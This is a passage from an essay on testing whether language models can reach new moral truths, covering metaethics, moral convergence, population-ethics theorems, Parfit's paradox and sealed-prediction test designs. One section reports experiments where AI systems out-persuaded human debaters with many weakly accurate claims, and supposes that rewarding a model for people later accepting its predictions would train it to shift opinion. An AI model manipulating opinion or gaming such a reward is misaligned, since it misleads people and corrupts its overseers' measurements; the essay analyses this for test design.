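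McGrath is more hopeful in her 2019 book, where she argues that experience can confirm or undermine moral beliefs in the same ways as other beliefs. Phillips (2020) describes one of McGrath's cases in *Moral Knowledge*, a review of the book. You think some behaviour is seriously wrong, then discover that a person you consider morally upright does it regularly. You might reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. Phillips finds this persuasive, but adds that the observation bears on the moral question only if you already believe the person is upright. Someone who already trusted a model's moral judgement could likewise treat its answers as evidence, but the holdout test was supposed to establish that trust.

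### Mathematics and perception

Mathematics has no experiments either, and few people conclude that its theorems are mere opinion. Michael Huemer, a moral realist, argues from this comparison that we have reliable ways of forming beliefs about numbers even though numbers don't cause anything, so the fact that wrongness doesn't cause anything is no reason to deny that we can know about it.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks all knowledge comes from experiments. But mathematicians can also settle a dispute by going through a proof line by line to find the faulty step, whereas a formal proof in ethics needs moral premises that somebody must first grant. Many mathematical claims also have consequences that people can check by counting.

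Decker and Groll's second example shows this. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a puzzle about a game show with a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the others. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. You may then switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant said you should switch, and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to say she was wrong. She was right, because your first choice has a one-in-three chance of being the car, so switching wins two times in three. The controversy died down only after she and the magazine collected the results of about 1,000 school experiments.

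Decker and Groll use the Monty Hall case to argue that vos Savant knew the answer by argument even while her apparent equals disagreed. Cosker-Rowland replies that McGrath can add further exceptions, such as when the other side has left good arguments unanswered. I agree that vos Savant knew. But a test has to show other people who is right. Schoolchildren could do that in her case by playing the game and counting the wins, but counting can't settle whether it is wrong to eat meat.

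McGrath also considers whether some moral truths are as evident as 1 + 1 = 2. "Slavery is unjust" seems that evident to many people now, but she points out that it would have seemed obviously false to countless people who fully understood it. Phillips thinks she chose the wrong example and that claims such as "that an action would cause pain is a reason not to do it" are better candidates. He is probably right, but people have accepted that kind of claim for so long that it would be useless in a test of moral novelty.

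A sceptic could object that we check perception only with more perception, by looking again, touching the thing or asking someone else to look, so moral judgement should not be held to a higher standard. One difference is that the senses can contradict one another, as when a stick half in water looks bent but feels straight. Moral judgements can conflict too, and people do revise them, so this is only a difference of degree. The larger difference is that acting on a perceptual mistake can produce a result that contradicts it, even if nobody had recognised the mistake. Someone who misjudges the depth of a river gets wet where they expected to stay dry, but someone who wrongly believes that slavery is permissible may get rich from it without meeting any result that contradicts the belief.

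Some realists would reject this contrast because they think moral facts are natural facts, which can have effects. If wrongness consisted in causing suffering, for example, doctors and surveys could help detect it by measuring suffering. But the claim that wrongness consists in causing suffering would still rest on moral argument.

### Convergence as evidence

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses moral agreement as evidence for moral realism, whereas philosophers more often cite disagreement as evidence against it. He thinks moral opinion has moved in one direction for centuries because that direction is correct, and he defends the premise that the four-step argument leaves open.

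Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Slavery, once legal in much of the world, is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote. Torture and conquest are much less respectable than they once were. Huemer compares these changes to astronomy, where early societies told very different stories about the Earth's origin and later ones converged on the same account. He argues that if people have some imperfect ability to grasp moral truths, we should expect ethics to converge in a similar way.

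In his account, most people absorb the morality around them, but a few are slightly less biased and see slightly further. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but still thought that atheists should not be tolerated. Reformers like Locke tend to argue better than their opponents and hold more influential positions, so opinion shifts a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there.

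Huemer claims that the injustice of slavery made its abolition predictable, not that the injustice physically caused it. He reasons that because moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is seriously unjust, people would probably come to see it as unjust, and that people tend to abolish practices they see as unjust.

If this is right, later agreement is a very noisy measurement of moral truth, and the fraction in Bayes' rule is above 1. But the argument depends almost entirely on the first claim in the explanation, which history alone can't establish. To observe that beliefs became more accurate, you have to know which ones were accurate. Huemer instead infers the tendency as the best explanation of the trend. That inference is legitimate, but its strength depends on how poorly the other explanations account for the trend.

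His mechanism also works too well. If reforms succeed because authors, professors and politicians support them, then whatever those people believe will tend to spread, and in the early twentieth century many of them believed in eugenics. Huemer adds that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. Support for immigrants' equal rights, which Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues found to be falling, looks like one. (Choosing the issues with hindsight makes the trend look smoother as well.)

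### Street's evolutionary challenge

Sharon Street thinks the trouble lies further back, in the judgements from which all moral reflection starts. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that natural selection strongly shaped these judgements. We care about our children, return favours and resent people who harm us, and creatures with those tendencies left more descendants than creatures without them. Street asks realists how moral truths independent of our attitudes could be related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped those attitudes.

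If the realist sees no relation, our values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda but goes wherever the wind and tides take it, and could arrive only by luck. If the realist replies that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, that is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who felt they ought to help a crying baby had more surviving children, whether or not it was independently true that they ought to. The feeling linked a situation to a useful response, as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. Adding independent moral truths to this account explains nothing more.

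Street accepts that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but this does not show that centuries of reflection corrected evolution's influence on them. We reflect on a value by testing it against other values, and if evolution distorted all of them, we are testing with "contaminated tools".

If she is right, even another two centuries of argument would not make moral opinion a measurement of independent moral truths. A language model's agreement would not be independent evidence either, because the model learned its moral vocabulary and examples from the same people and may share their errors.

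Huemer has a good reply to part of this. Evolution would lead us to expect people to favour their relatives and their own group, and liberal values oppose those biases. Liberal values also spread much too fast for genes to explain. But Street's argument doesn't depend on liberal values being genetic. Reformers have often extended feelings that evolution can explain, such as pity and a sense of fair exchange, to people whom others had left out. The Germantown Quakers did this when they applied the golden rule to slaves.

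*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a university handout, sets out another common reply, that the argument would prove too much. Evolution also shaped our judgements about what to believe and why, so the argument would make reasons for belief depend on our attitudes too, which many philosophers find absurd. Street offers her evolutionary premises as informed speculation. She concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes, not that nothing is right or wrong, and this conclusion changes what later agreement could show.

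### Wealth, power and imitation

Huemer considers several rival explanations of the liberal trend, including that people become more liberal when they are prosperous and secure. He objects that aristocrats were prosperous and secure but did much of the oppressing, and that he sees no reason why such a disposition would have evolved. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a reason in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). For much of human history, strangers could bring disease or violence, so hostility to them was often advantageous. A flexible disposition, hostile under threat and more open in safety, would have done better than a fixed one. Also, an aristocrat with armed rivals and resentful peasants may have been prosperous but not secure.

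Slavery may have declined because it became less profitable as economies industrialised. Huemer objects that this would leave votes for women, the decline of torture and the spread of democracy as a remarkable set of coincidences. His objection works against a separate explanation for each reform, but not against a common cause, such as rising wealth and schooling, that pushed many attitudes in the same direction at once.

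Countries also influence one another. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, it used treaties and its navy to make other countries stop theirs. Governments copy laws from states whose trade or approval they want. Huemer charts abolition in 49 countries, but these aren't 49 separate observations. Under the design effect used earlier for related test questions, the equivalent number of independent countries is

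$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{49}{1 + 48 \times 0.5} \approx 2$$

if ρ, the degree to which their decisions go together, is 0.5. That value is invented, and the real one could be much lower. But an astronomer in Japan can repeat an observation made in France, while a parliament that copies another country's law hasn't repeated anything.

None of this shows that liberal values are mistaken. Safety and schooling might be what people need to see moral truths more clearly. But then the same history fits both explanations and gives us little reason to prefer one. I think the trend is decent evidence against pure random drift but only slight evidence for realism.

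### Progress by whose standards?

Calling the trend progress seems to assume that our present values are right. Someone in 1780 could have looked back on the growth of the slave trade and called that progress too.

Michele Moody-Adams offers a way to avoid some of this circularity. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), she argues that moral progress usually comes from understanding more deeply the ideas people already have, such as justice, and putting that understanding into practice. On this view, critics can hold a society to its own standards. The Germantown protest, whose readers already condemned theft, did this by comparing people who buy slaves to people who buy stolen goods.

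This helps a tester, who could ask whether a model's new claim follows from principles that its sources accepted. But most principles can develop in more than one direction. A defender of slavery could appeal to respect for property, which the same readers also accepted. Deciding which development is deeper takes moral judgement.

Buchanan and Powell treat wider inclusion as an important kind of progress but don't define progress by it alone. A tester can also look for less obviously moral signs, such as whether people had accurate information and whether those affected had a say. The tester can check these without first deciding whether slavery is wrong, but still needs a reason to think that a process with these features leads to better moral views. That reason can't be that the process led to our own views.

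### A model from 1780 condemns slavery

Suppose a tester trains a model only on text from before 1780, with perfect leakage controls, and asks it about slavery. The model writes that slavery is wrong and that no one may own another person. The tester checks the answer against today's laws and marks it correct.

The claim that slavery is wrong wasn't new in 1780, since Gregory of Nyssa had made it centuries earlier. It also wasn't a prediction, since a person could have condemned slavery and expected it to last forever. If the tester had asked whether most countries would ban slavery within two centuries, "yes" would have been a correct forecast, whatever the nature of morality. But when the tester compares a condemnation with later opinion, the meaning of a match depends on what moral claims are.

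For a moral realist, the condemnation of slavery was already true in 1780, when slavery was legal in much of the world, and it would still be true if abolition had failed. A realist who accepts Huemer's case can treat the later agreement as a little evidence that the model's claim was correct. It is even weaker evidence that the model judges moral claims reliably, because it concerns only one right answer. A realist who rejects Huemer's case can still mark the claim true, but would be relying on their own reasons for condemning slavery, which the tester could have used in 1780.

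For a constructivist, moral truth is what people would accept under fair and informed conditions, so later opinion counts to the extent that history resembled those conditions. Former slaves published accounts of their lives, and false beliefs about race became less common, which brought the agreement closer to those conditions. But governments also ended slavery through war and under foreign pressure, which are harder to treat as fair procedures. The success therefore gives some support to the claim, but the tester has to study how abolition happened as well as when.

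Street describes another version of constructivism, on which a person's reasons depend on what that person would judge after bringing all their judgements into balance. On this version, other people's agreement may be irrelevant. Killoren argues that many defenders of slavery were consistent and had the same facts as their opponents. If a slaveholder would still have approved of slavery after any amount of reflection, the model's condemnation might not give him a reason to stop on this version, even if everyone later agreed with it. Sherman doubts that defenders of slavery had the relevant facts, because misinformation about race was widespread.

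To an expressivist, the model has produced a sentence that people use to express disapproval of slavery, and many more people came to share that disapproval. The tester can still call the answer right, and most expressivists would be happy to do the same. In calling it right, though, the tester is condemning slavery too, not reporting something that the test discovered. (Whether a language model has any disapproval to express is a separate question, and matching later opinion doesn't answer it.)

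An error theorist thinks that the condemnation is false, because no act has the property of being wrong. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) says that part of the usual case for such scepticism is that people's moral views often seem to reflect private interest, cultural practice or biology more than independent moral facts. On this view, abolitionist belief was a mistake that spread, and the model's high score shows only that it matched that mistake. The error theorist can still be very glad that the belief spread.

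### Predictions that bring about their own success

A moral prediction that a model makes today may change the outcome used to score it, because people can read the prediction. This is a problem for prospective tests, which otherwise protect well against hindsight. A test of a model trained only on text up to 1780 doesn't have this problem. Nobody in the nineteenth century could read the model's output, so it can't have helped to end slavery.

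In science, publishing a list of promising materials can raise a team's hit rate, since laboratories may study those materials because they are on the list. But publicity doesn't change a material's power factor. If the answer key is whether people later accept a moral claim, publicity can change the outcome being measured. People who read that a cause will win may join it, give it money or stop opposing it. Later writers may also use the model to draft articles, so part of the answer key would come from the system under test.

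A system that talks to people can influence their opinions more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the proposals themselves. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

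The effect extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and one with a professional canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence.

Most of the AI's effect on opinion wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. Suppose a system predicts that most people will accept some new duty by 2040, when only 47% would have accepted it without its influence. The system talks to a third of the population and turns 12% of those people from no to yes. Support rises by 4 points to 51%, and the prediction comes true. If the conversions faded as much as the effect in the experiments did, only about 0.6 of the 4 points would remain, and the prediction would fail. One conversation with each person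 probably wouldn't be enough to make the prediction come true, but hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

If people were persuaded only by good arguments, their acceptance of a claim would be some evidence of its merit. The experiments give little reason to think they are. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were inaccurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, so much of that advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information. These were conversations about policy with paid volunteers, and deeper moral convictions may be harder to change. The debaters had also picked the side they thought was easier to argue, so the experiments can't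 show how well the same systems would have done on the other side. If a system could move people about equally far in either direction, their agreement would be almost no evidence of which side was right.

A developer could unintentionally train a model to influence moral opinion. Suppose a company rewarded a model whenever people later accepted its moral predictions. The model would receive the same reward for causing a change in opinion as for predicting one, so training would favour whichever was easier.

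## Tests that keep part of the scientific design

Later opinion is a poor measure of moral truth, but a tester can get a firmer answer by asking a narrower question than whether a moral claim is true. Evans lists three sources of examples for judging a system's work: people who rate it, algorithms that check it (for example, by applying the rules of a game to determine who won), and the historical record. Five partial tests use these sources. All five are still proposals as complete tests, though researchers have already tried parts of several.

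### Proofs about moral principles

Some claims about moral principles have proofs. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should rank gambles, given how its members rank them. He assumed that each person's preferences follow expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. He assumed the same of society's preferences. Finally, he assumed that if every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. It follows that society's utility *W* is a weighted sum of the individual utilities *U*ᵢ, plus a constant:

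$$W = \sum_i a_i U_i + b$$

The proof has two main steps. First, two gambles that give everyone the same expected utilities must have the same *W*, so *W* depends only on the list of individual utilities. Second, if you choose between two gambles at random, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities in the two gambles, weighted by the probabilities, and *W* averages in the same way. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant has both properties.

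Suppose Ann and Ben can share a prize equally, for 5 units of utility each, or toss a coin for all of it, worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Both options have an expected utility of 5 for each of them, so society must be indifferent. Someone who prefers sharing, because nobody ends up with nothing, has to drop the condition about indifference. Someone who thinks a coin toss is fairer than giving the whole prize to either of them outright has to deny that society's preferences follow expected utility theory, as the economist Peter Diamond did in 1967. The theorem doesn't settle whether either condition should be dropped.

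Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has more disturbing results. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living.

Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, derives this from two conditions that are hard to reject. The argument starts with a population at a welfare level of 100. Raising everyone to 101 and adding an equally large group at 95, with lives well worth living, seems to be an improvement. Bringing both groups to 99 then seems to be another improvement, because the average rises from 98 to 99 and the gains go to the people who had less. A population twice as large at 99 is therefore better than the original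 at 100. Repeating the two moves, with suitable numbers, lowers everyone's welfare a little each time until their lives are barely worth living.

Arrhenius has also proved several impossibility theorems, which show that no theory can meet all of a short list of conditions most people would want it to meet. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) presents one of these theorems as a list of six conclusions. Anyone who ranks all possible populations has to accept at least one of them. The list includes the Repugnant Conclusion and the claim that a population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off.

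Philosophers disagree about what to give up. Some accept the Repugnant Conclusion. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) mentions Larry Temkin's suggestion to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that a chain of improvements can end in something that isn't better than where it started. Parfit came to think that bringing both groups to 99 isn't clearly an improvement, because the best lives get slightly worse and this loss of quality can't be weighed precisely against the gains. Arrhenius replies that the best things in life could stay the same while only the pains are shared out differently, so there would be no loss of quality to weigh against the gains.

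Knutsson (2024) rejects a condition that most of the theorems assume, namely that extra happiness for people whose lives are already good can make up for somebody else's misery. He considers a theory defective if it allows this, so the theorems are no problem for his view. Even a complete computer check of the proofs would not affect any of these disagreements.

A tester could turn this into a temporal holdout test by freezing the input at the end of 1954. The text would include the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern but not Harsanyi's theorem. The model would have to propose conditions, state what follows from them, and write the proof for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A current model could look for a theorem that nobody has published.

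Much of what is needed to check proofs by computer already exists. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in a proof assistant called Lean 4, though no machine-checked version of Harsanyi's own theorem seems to have appeared. Checking is useful even for famous results. Kenneth Arrow's theorem says that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a few reasonable conditions. According to *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021), Arrow's original statement was wrong for more than three options, and other researchers found the counterexample.

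Computers can also search for such theorems. *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014) describes the usual method, in which researchers prove that any impossibility in a small case extends to cases of every size, then have a computer work through the small case. In 2011 Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss applied it to 20 principles for ranking sets of objects and found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new. To beat this demanding baseline, a language model would have to propose the principles as well as find the conflicts between them.

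Language models already help with the proofs. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) checks versions of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God in two proof assistants. Its author developed some of the code with Claude, then checked and revised every claim. The result establishes only what follows from Gödel's axioms, so an atheist can accept it and still reject the axioms.

Success here would be a new and correct claim that certain principles conflict, which could be graded without relying on moral opinion. The result would fail if someone had already proved it, or if its English summary didn't match the formal statement, which a proof assistant can't detect. The theorem could also be empty, since anyone can write down contradictory principles if nobody has to believe them.

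### The Mere Addition Paradox and a model from 1930

Philosophers write most of their arguments in ordinary prose, so a proof assistant can't score them directly. But a tester can check whether a model reaches an argument that philosophers later thought important. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox is a good candidate for a vintage model like talkie, whose cut-off date is the end of 1930, because the ideas it uses are old but the argument itself appeared half a century later.

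Parfit compares three populations without giving numbers, so these are invented:

| Population | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion and another 10 billion | 100 and 60 | 1,600 billion | 80 |
| B | 20 billion | 85 | 1,700 billion | 85 |

The extra people in A+ have lives worth living, affect nobody else, and suffer no social injustice. Parfit imagines them on the far side of an Atlantic that nobody has yet crossed. Most people would accept three judgements about these populations:

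- A+ is not worse than A, since it only adds people who are glad to be alive.
- B is better than A+, since the worse-off half gains 25 and the better-off half loses only 15.
- B is worse than A, since everyone in B has a lower quality of life than everyone in A.

These judgements can't all be true. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is not worse than A. Parfit points out that we can't resolve this by weighing equality against total benefit, as we could in an ordinary conflict between values, because each judgement already takes everything into account. He concludes that we must give up one of them.

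A tester has to know how much of this was in print by 1930. Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, that utilitarians should want the population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls. In the table, that rule puts B first and A last. Broad (1930), in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, drew the same consequence from utilitarianism and said acting on it would "quite certainly be wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* also cites two pages by J. M. E. McTaggart from 1927.

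So a model with this cut-off date would deserve no credit for noticing that utilitarianism favours huge populations of less happy people, or for objecting to that. The preference for equality was also available, because Sidgwick recommends it in the same chapter for choosing between ways of sharing out the same total. These authors don't seem to have thought of the middle population, A+, or the contradiction it produces. The tester would still have to search the frozen text for both, in case a forgotten author did.

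Hindsight could also distort that search. Sidgwick writes that his conclusion "wears a certain air of absurdity" to common sense because it is so exact, when real calculations about happiness are so rough. A reader who knows the Repugnant Conclusion could mistake the quoted phrase for an early complaint about it.

The prompt must not describe A+, because a tester who sets out all three populations and asks which judgements conflict has already done the philosophical work. A fairer prompt would contain only the dispute that was already in print: "Some writers hold that a nation should grow until the sum of its happiness is greatest, even if each person is then less happy. Others hold that this would be wrong. Examine both opinions, using examples." If this prompt produces nothing new, the tester can add hints one at a time, starting with a suggestion to consider people whose existence affects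 nobody else.

Before running the model, the testers should write down what an answer must contain: a harmless addition of people, a move to equality at a level below the original one, and the inconsistency. They can then use blind matching, in which judges read each output alongside summaries of ten arguments about population and say which argument it contains, if any. One summary describes Parfit's paradox, and the other nine are decoys. Several decoys can come from Parfit's own book, such as his objection that if only average welfare matters, it would be better for every nation except the happiest to die out. The judges shouldn't know which argument is the target, and some of the texts they match should come from books published before 1931 instead of the model. Philosophers from other fields would be the best judges, since a specialist would recognise the paradox and guess the purpose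 of the test.

Suppose the judges match the paradox to 8 of the model's 20 outputs and to 1 of 20 passages from old books on population. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. This would be good evidence that the model can produce the argument, but it would count as only one rediscovery because all 20 outputs are about the same paradox. The tester also chose the paradox because it became famous, so the score leaves out any equally good argument that nobody has noticed yet.

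The nearest trial so far used modern models. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethical theories. They gave twelve models either the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the conclusion and asked for the premises. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that were right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it found):

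$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, partly because they listed too many answers. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.5 had a recall of 0.797 but a precision of only 0.344, which gives an F1 of about 0.48. When the researchers told it how many premises to find, its score on those questions rose from 0.510 to 0.662.

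Kierans and colleagues also removed the passage that contained the argument. Scores hardly fell, and some rose, because the models already knew these arguments from their training. Even a high score therefore doesn't show that a modern model can work out a published argument for itself.

Their scoring also calls for caution. The language model used as a judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and it could give zero to a model that correctly split a conclusion into two halves. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) is more encouraging about models as judges of philosophical arguments, and finds that newer and larger ones usually do better. But ranking the models doesn't show that the best are good enough, and any modern judge would know Parfit's paradox well enough to read it into a vague answer.

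A clean success would show that a model can combine published ideas into an argument that was not in its input, which is more than any test on moral text has shown so far. It wouldn't show which of the three beliefs is false. A success wouldn't count if a summary of Parfit had leaked into the training data, if the paradox had been stated before 1931, or if the prompt revealed the middle population. A failure by a model as weak as talkie would mean little unless its modern twin could state the paradox.

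### Real and altered ethics abstracts

BrainBench could have a counterpart in ethics. The tester would collect finished papers that their authors have not posted anywhere, and a philosopher would reverse each conclusion and adjust the rest of the abstract to fit. A model whose training ended before the papers appeared would then try to pick the original abstract, either by answering directly or by assigning it the lower perplexity. Conference talks and drafts on personal websites could leak the answer, so the authors would have to say where they had shared the work.

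Ethicists who hadn't read the papers would provide a human baseline. Another baseline is a simple program that picks the conclusion that shares more words with the opening sentences, since shared wording may reveal the correct one.

Even a very high score would measure only the prediction of philosophers. Suppose exactly one conclusion in each pair is correct, and the authors are right in 60% of their papers. A system that always chose the correct conclusion would score 60%. A system that identified the author's conclusion 90% of the time, regardless of whether it was correct, would score 90%, and the share of its choices that were correct would be

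$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

The better philosopher would lose by 30 points. In neuroscience this can happen only when a study's result was a fluke. Ethics papers that report theorems are a partial exception, since a proof can show that the altered conclusion is false.

Authors also change their minds. According to Arrhenius, Parfit suggested in a lecture that outcomes are hard to compare when they contain different numbers of people. Arrhenius wrote a criticism for the same journal issue as Parfit's paper and urged him to appeal to conflicts between values instead. Parfit did so at the last minute, so Arrhenius's article attacked a view that Parfit no longer defended. If a tester had altered the lecture's abstract to state the other view, the "false" version would have matched what Parfit published.

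The authors also aren't a random sample of people who have thought about the question. Knutsson suspects that those who publish on population ethics tend to find it unsolved or want to promote a position. He thinks largely correct answers appeared decades ago and got too little attention. If he is right, a model's predictions could match the literature perfectly and still give those answers too little weight.

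The test would still help measure how predictable moral philosophy is. A paper whose conclusion every model rejects might be worth a closer look, though it could just as easily be a bad paper.

### Facts on which a moral conclusion depends

Many moral disputes depend partly on factual questions, and answers to those can be checked against known results. Sidgwick thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to disregard the pleasure of any sentient being, so on his view, how we should treat crabs depends on whether they feel anything. Nobody can observe an animal's pain directly, but biologists can test for signs of it, such as whether an injured animal stops guarding its wound after being given a painkiller.

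The tester would give a model only the scientific literature from before such an experiment, ask it to predict the result, and compare its predictions with those of biologists. Several teams have run tests of this kind on other scientific questions. Choosing the questions for their moral importance and asking the model to find them are still proposals.

In the second task, the model would have to name a moral principle that people already accept and an untested factual claim that, if true, would change what the principle requires. This resembles Swanson's reasoning about fish oil, with a principle in place of a disease. Biologists would then test the factual claim.

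The link between fact and verdict can be surprising. Suppose a world has 100 people with a welfare of 10 each and 1,000 wild animals, and someone believes that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. Should ten more people come into existence, each with a welfare of 5? If the animals feel nothing, only the people count, and the average falls from 10 to about 9.5, so the answer is no. If each animal's life is so painful that it has a welfare of −10, the average is

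$$\frac{100 \times 10 + 1000 \times (-10)}{1100} \approx -8.2$$

before the ten people are added and about −8.1 afterwards, so the answer is yes. A fact about animal nerves has reversed a verdict about human births.

It also makes the principle look much worse. Adding 1,000 miserable lives at −1 each would raise the average to about −4.8, which is better by this principle than adding the ten happy people. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that average utilitarianism and some related views have this consequence whenever the rest of the population is large enough and has negative average welfare. A model that noticed the connection would have made a contribution even if nobody accepted the principle afterwards.

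Parfit uses a similar dependence as an objection. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, but he says that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant". So discovering a fact may not settle a dispute, because people may disagree about whether that fact should matter.

If the prediction came true, it would support the factual premise and the conditional moral claim that anyone who accepts this principle should now draw this conclusion. If biologists predicted the result equally well, the claim that the model had added anything would fail. A sceptic can accept the experiment and still deny that the animal feels pain, since the animal might change how it treats a wound without feeling anything.

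### Moral claims under seal

Another proposal is to ask today's models for moral claims, lock the claims away, and have people judge them decades later. This prospective test needs no vintage model. The informal experiment on present-day taboos addressed a similar question, but had no later date for scoring.

The model would list perhaps ten claims, each with its argument and the facts it assumes. The tester would save the list in a file with a long random string at the end and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Nobody can read the claims from the hash, and the random string stops people from checking guesses against it. The tester would later release the file so that anyone could confirm that it matches the hash.

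Ethicists should write some claims for the same file, which would provide a human baseline, and the judges shouldn't know who wrote which. The criteria also have to go on record at the start, with separate scores for separate questions:

- Did anyone state the claim, or make the argument for it, before the sealing date?
- Have its factual assumptions held up?
- After reading the best case on each side, do the judges find the claim better supported than its denial?
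- How many people now accept it, according to surveys and laws?

Choosing the judges is the hardest part, because ethics has no track record by which to choose them. Professional philosophers are good at spotting a bad argument or an old one, but Knutsson's point about who enters a field applies to them as well. People whom the claim would affect may know things that philosophers don't, but they may also have something to gain. A sensible compromise would be to draw judges by lot from several such groups, by a rule written down at the start, and to report each group's verdict separately, since an average could hide that the people who would bear the burden of a new duty all rejected it.

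Models could help search for earlier statements, but they shouldn't decide the moral questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* raises the worry that companies train models to please their users, and that safety training could make them worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. Its ranking of models didn't support this worry overall. But a test of moral novelty depends on judges who will question accepted ideas, so even a small bias of this sort would matter.

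Sealing the file keeps its text from persuading anyone, but the model could still make the same argument to millions of users while the file is sealed. The tester could use a model that the public can't use, put the same questions to public models at regular intervals, and exclude any claim that they also produce. That would remove many of the private model's best claims along with the contaminated ones.

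Another safeguard is to measure the effect of publicity. Suppose the model writes 100 claims for a larger version of the test, and the tester publishes 50 chosen at random and seals the rest. If people later accept 12 of the published claims and 6 of the sealed ones, publicity may have doubled the rate of acceptance, though with numbers this small the difference could easily be luck. The comparison also misses any general influence of AI systems on how people think about morality, because that would affect both halves. By the time anyone opens the file, the judges may have spent decades discussing ethics with chatbots, and no procedure fixed today can fully correct for that.

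If a claim passed, the tester could say that the model stated it before anyone else is known to have, and that a particular panel later found it well supported. The claim would not count as novel if someone had stated it earlier, or if its wording was vague enough to fit whatever people came to believe. The test would not settle whether the panel was right, which is a moral question.

The tests differ in how much they can establish about novelty, correctness and acceptance:

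| Test | Novelty | Correctness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about moral principles | Yes, if a search finds no earlier proof | Yes for the conflict between principles, no for the principles | No |
| Rediscovery of an argument | Only relative to the frozen text | The logic can be checked, but not the moral premises | No, because the tester picks an argument already known to have succeeded |
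| Real and altered abstracts | No, because the author had the idea first | No, except where the conclusion is a theorem | Only by the paper's author |
| Facts behind a moral conclusion | Yes for the fact, or for its link to a principle | Yes for the fact, no for the principle | No |
| Sealed moral claims | Yes, if a search finds no earlier statement | Only as far as one trusts the judges and criteria | Yes, but persuasion by AI systems can't be fully excluded |
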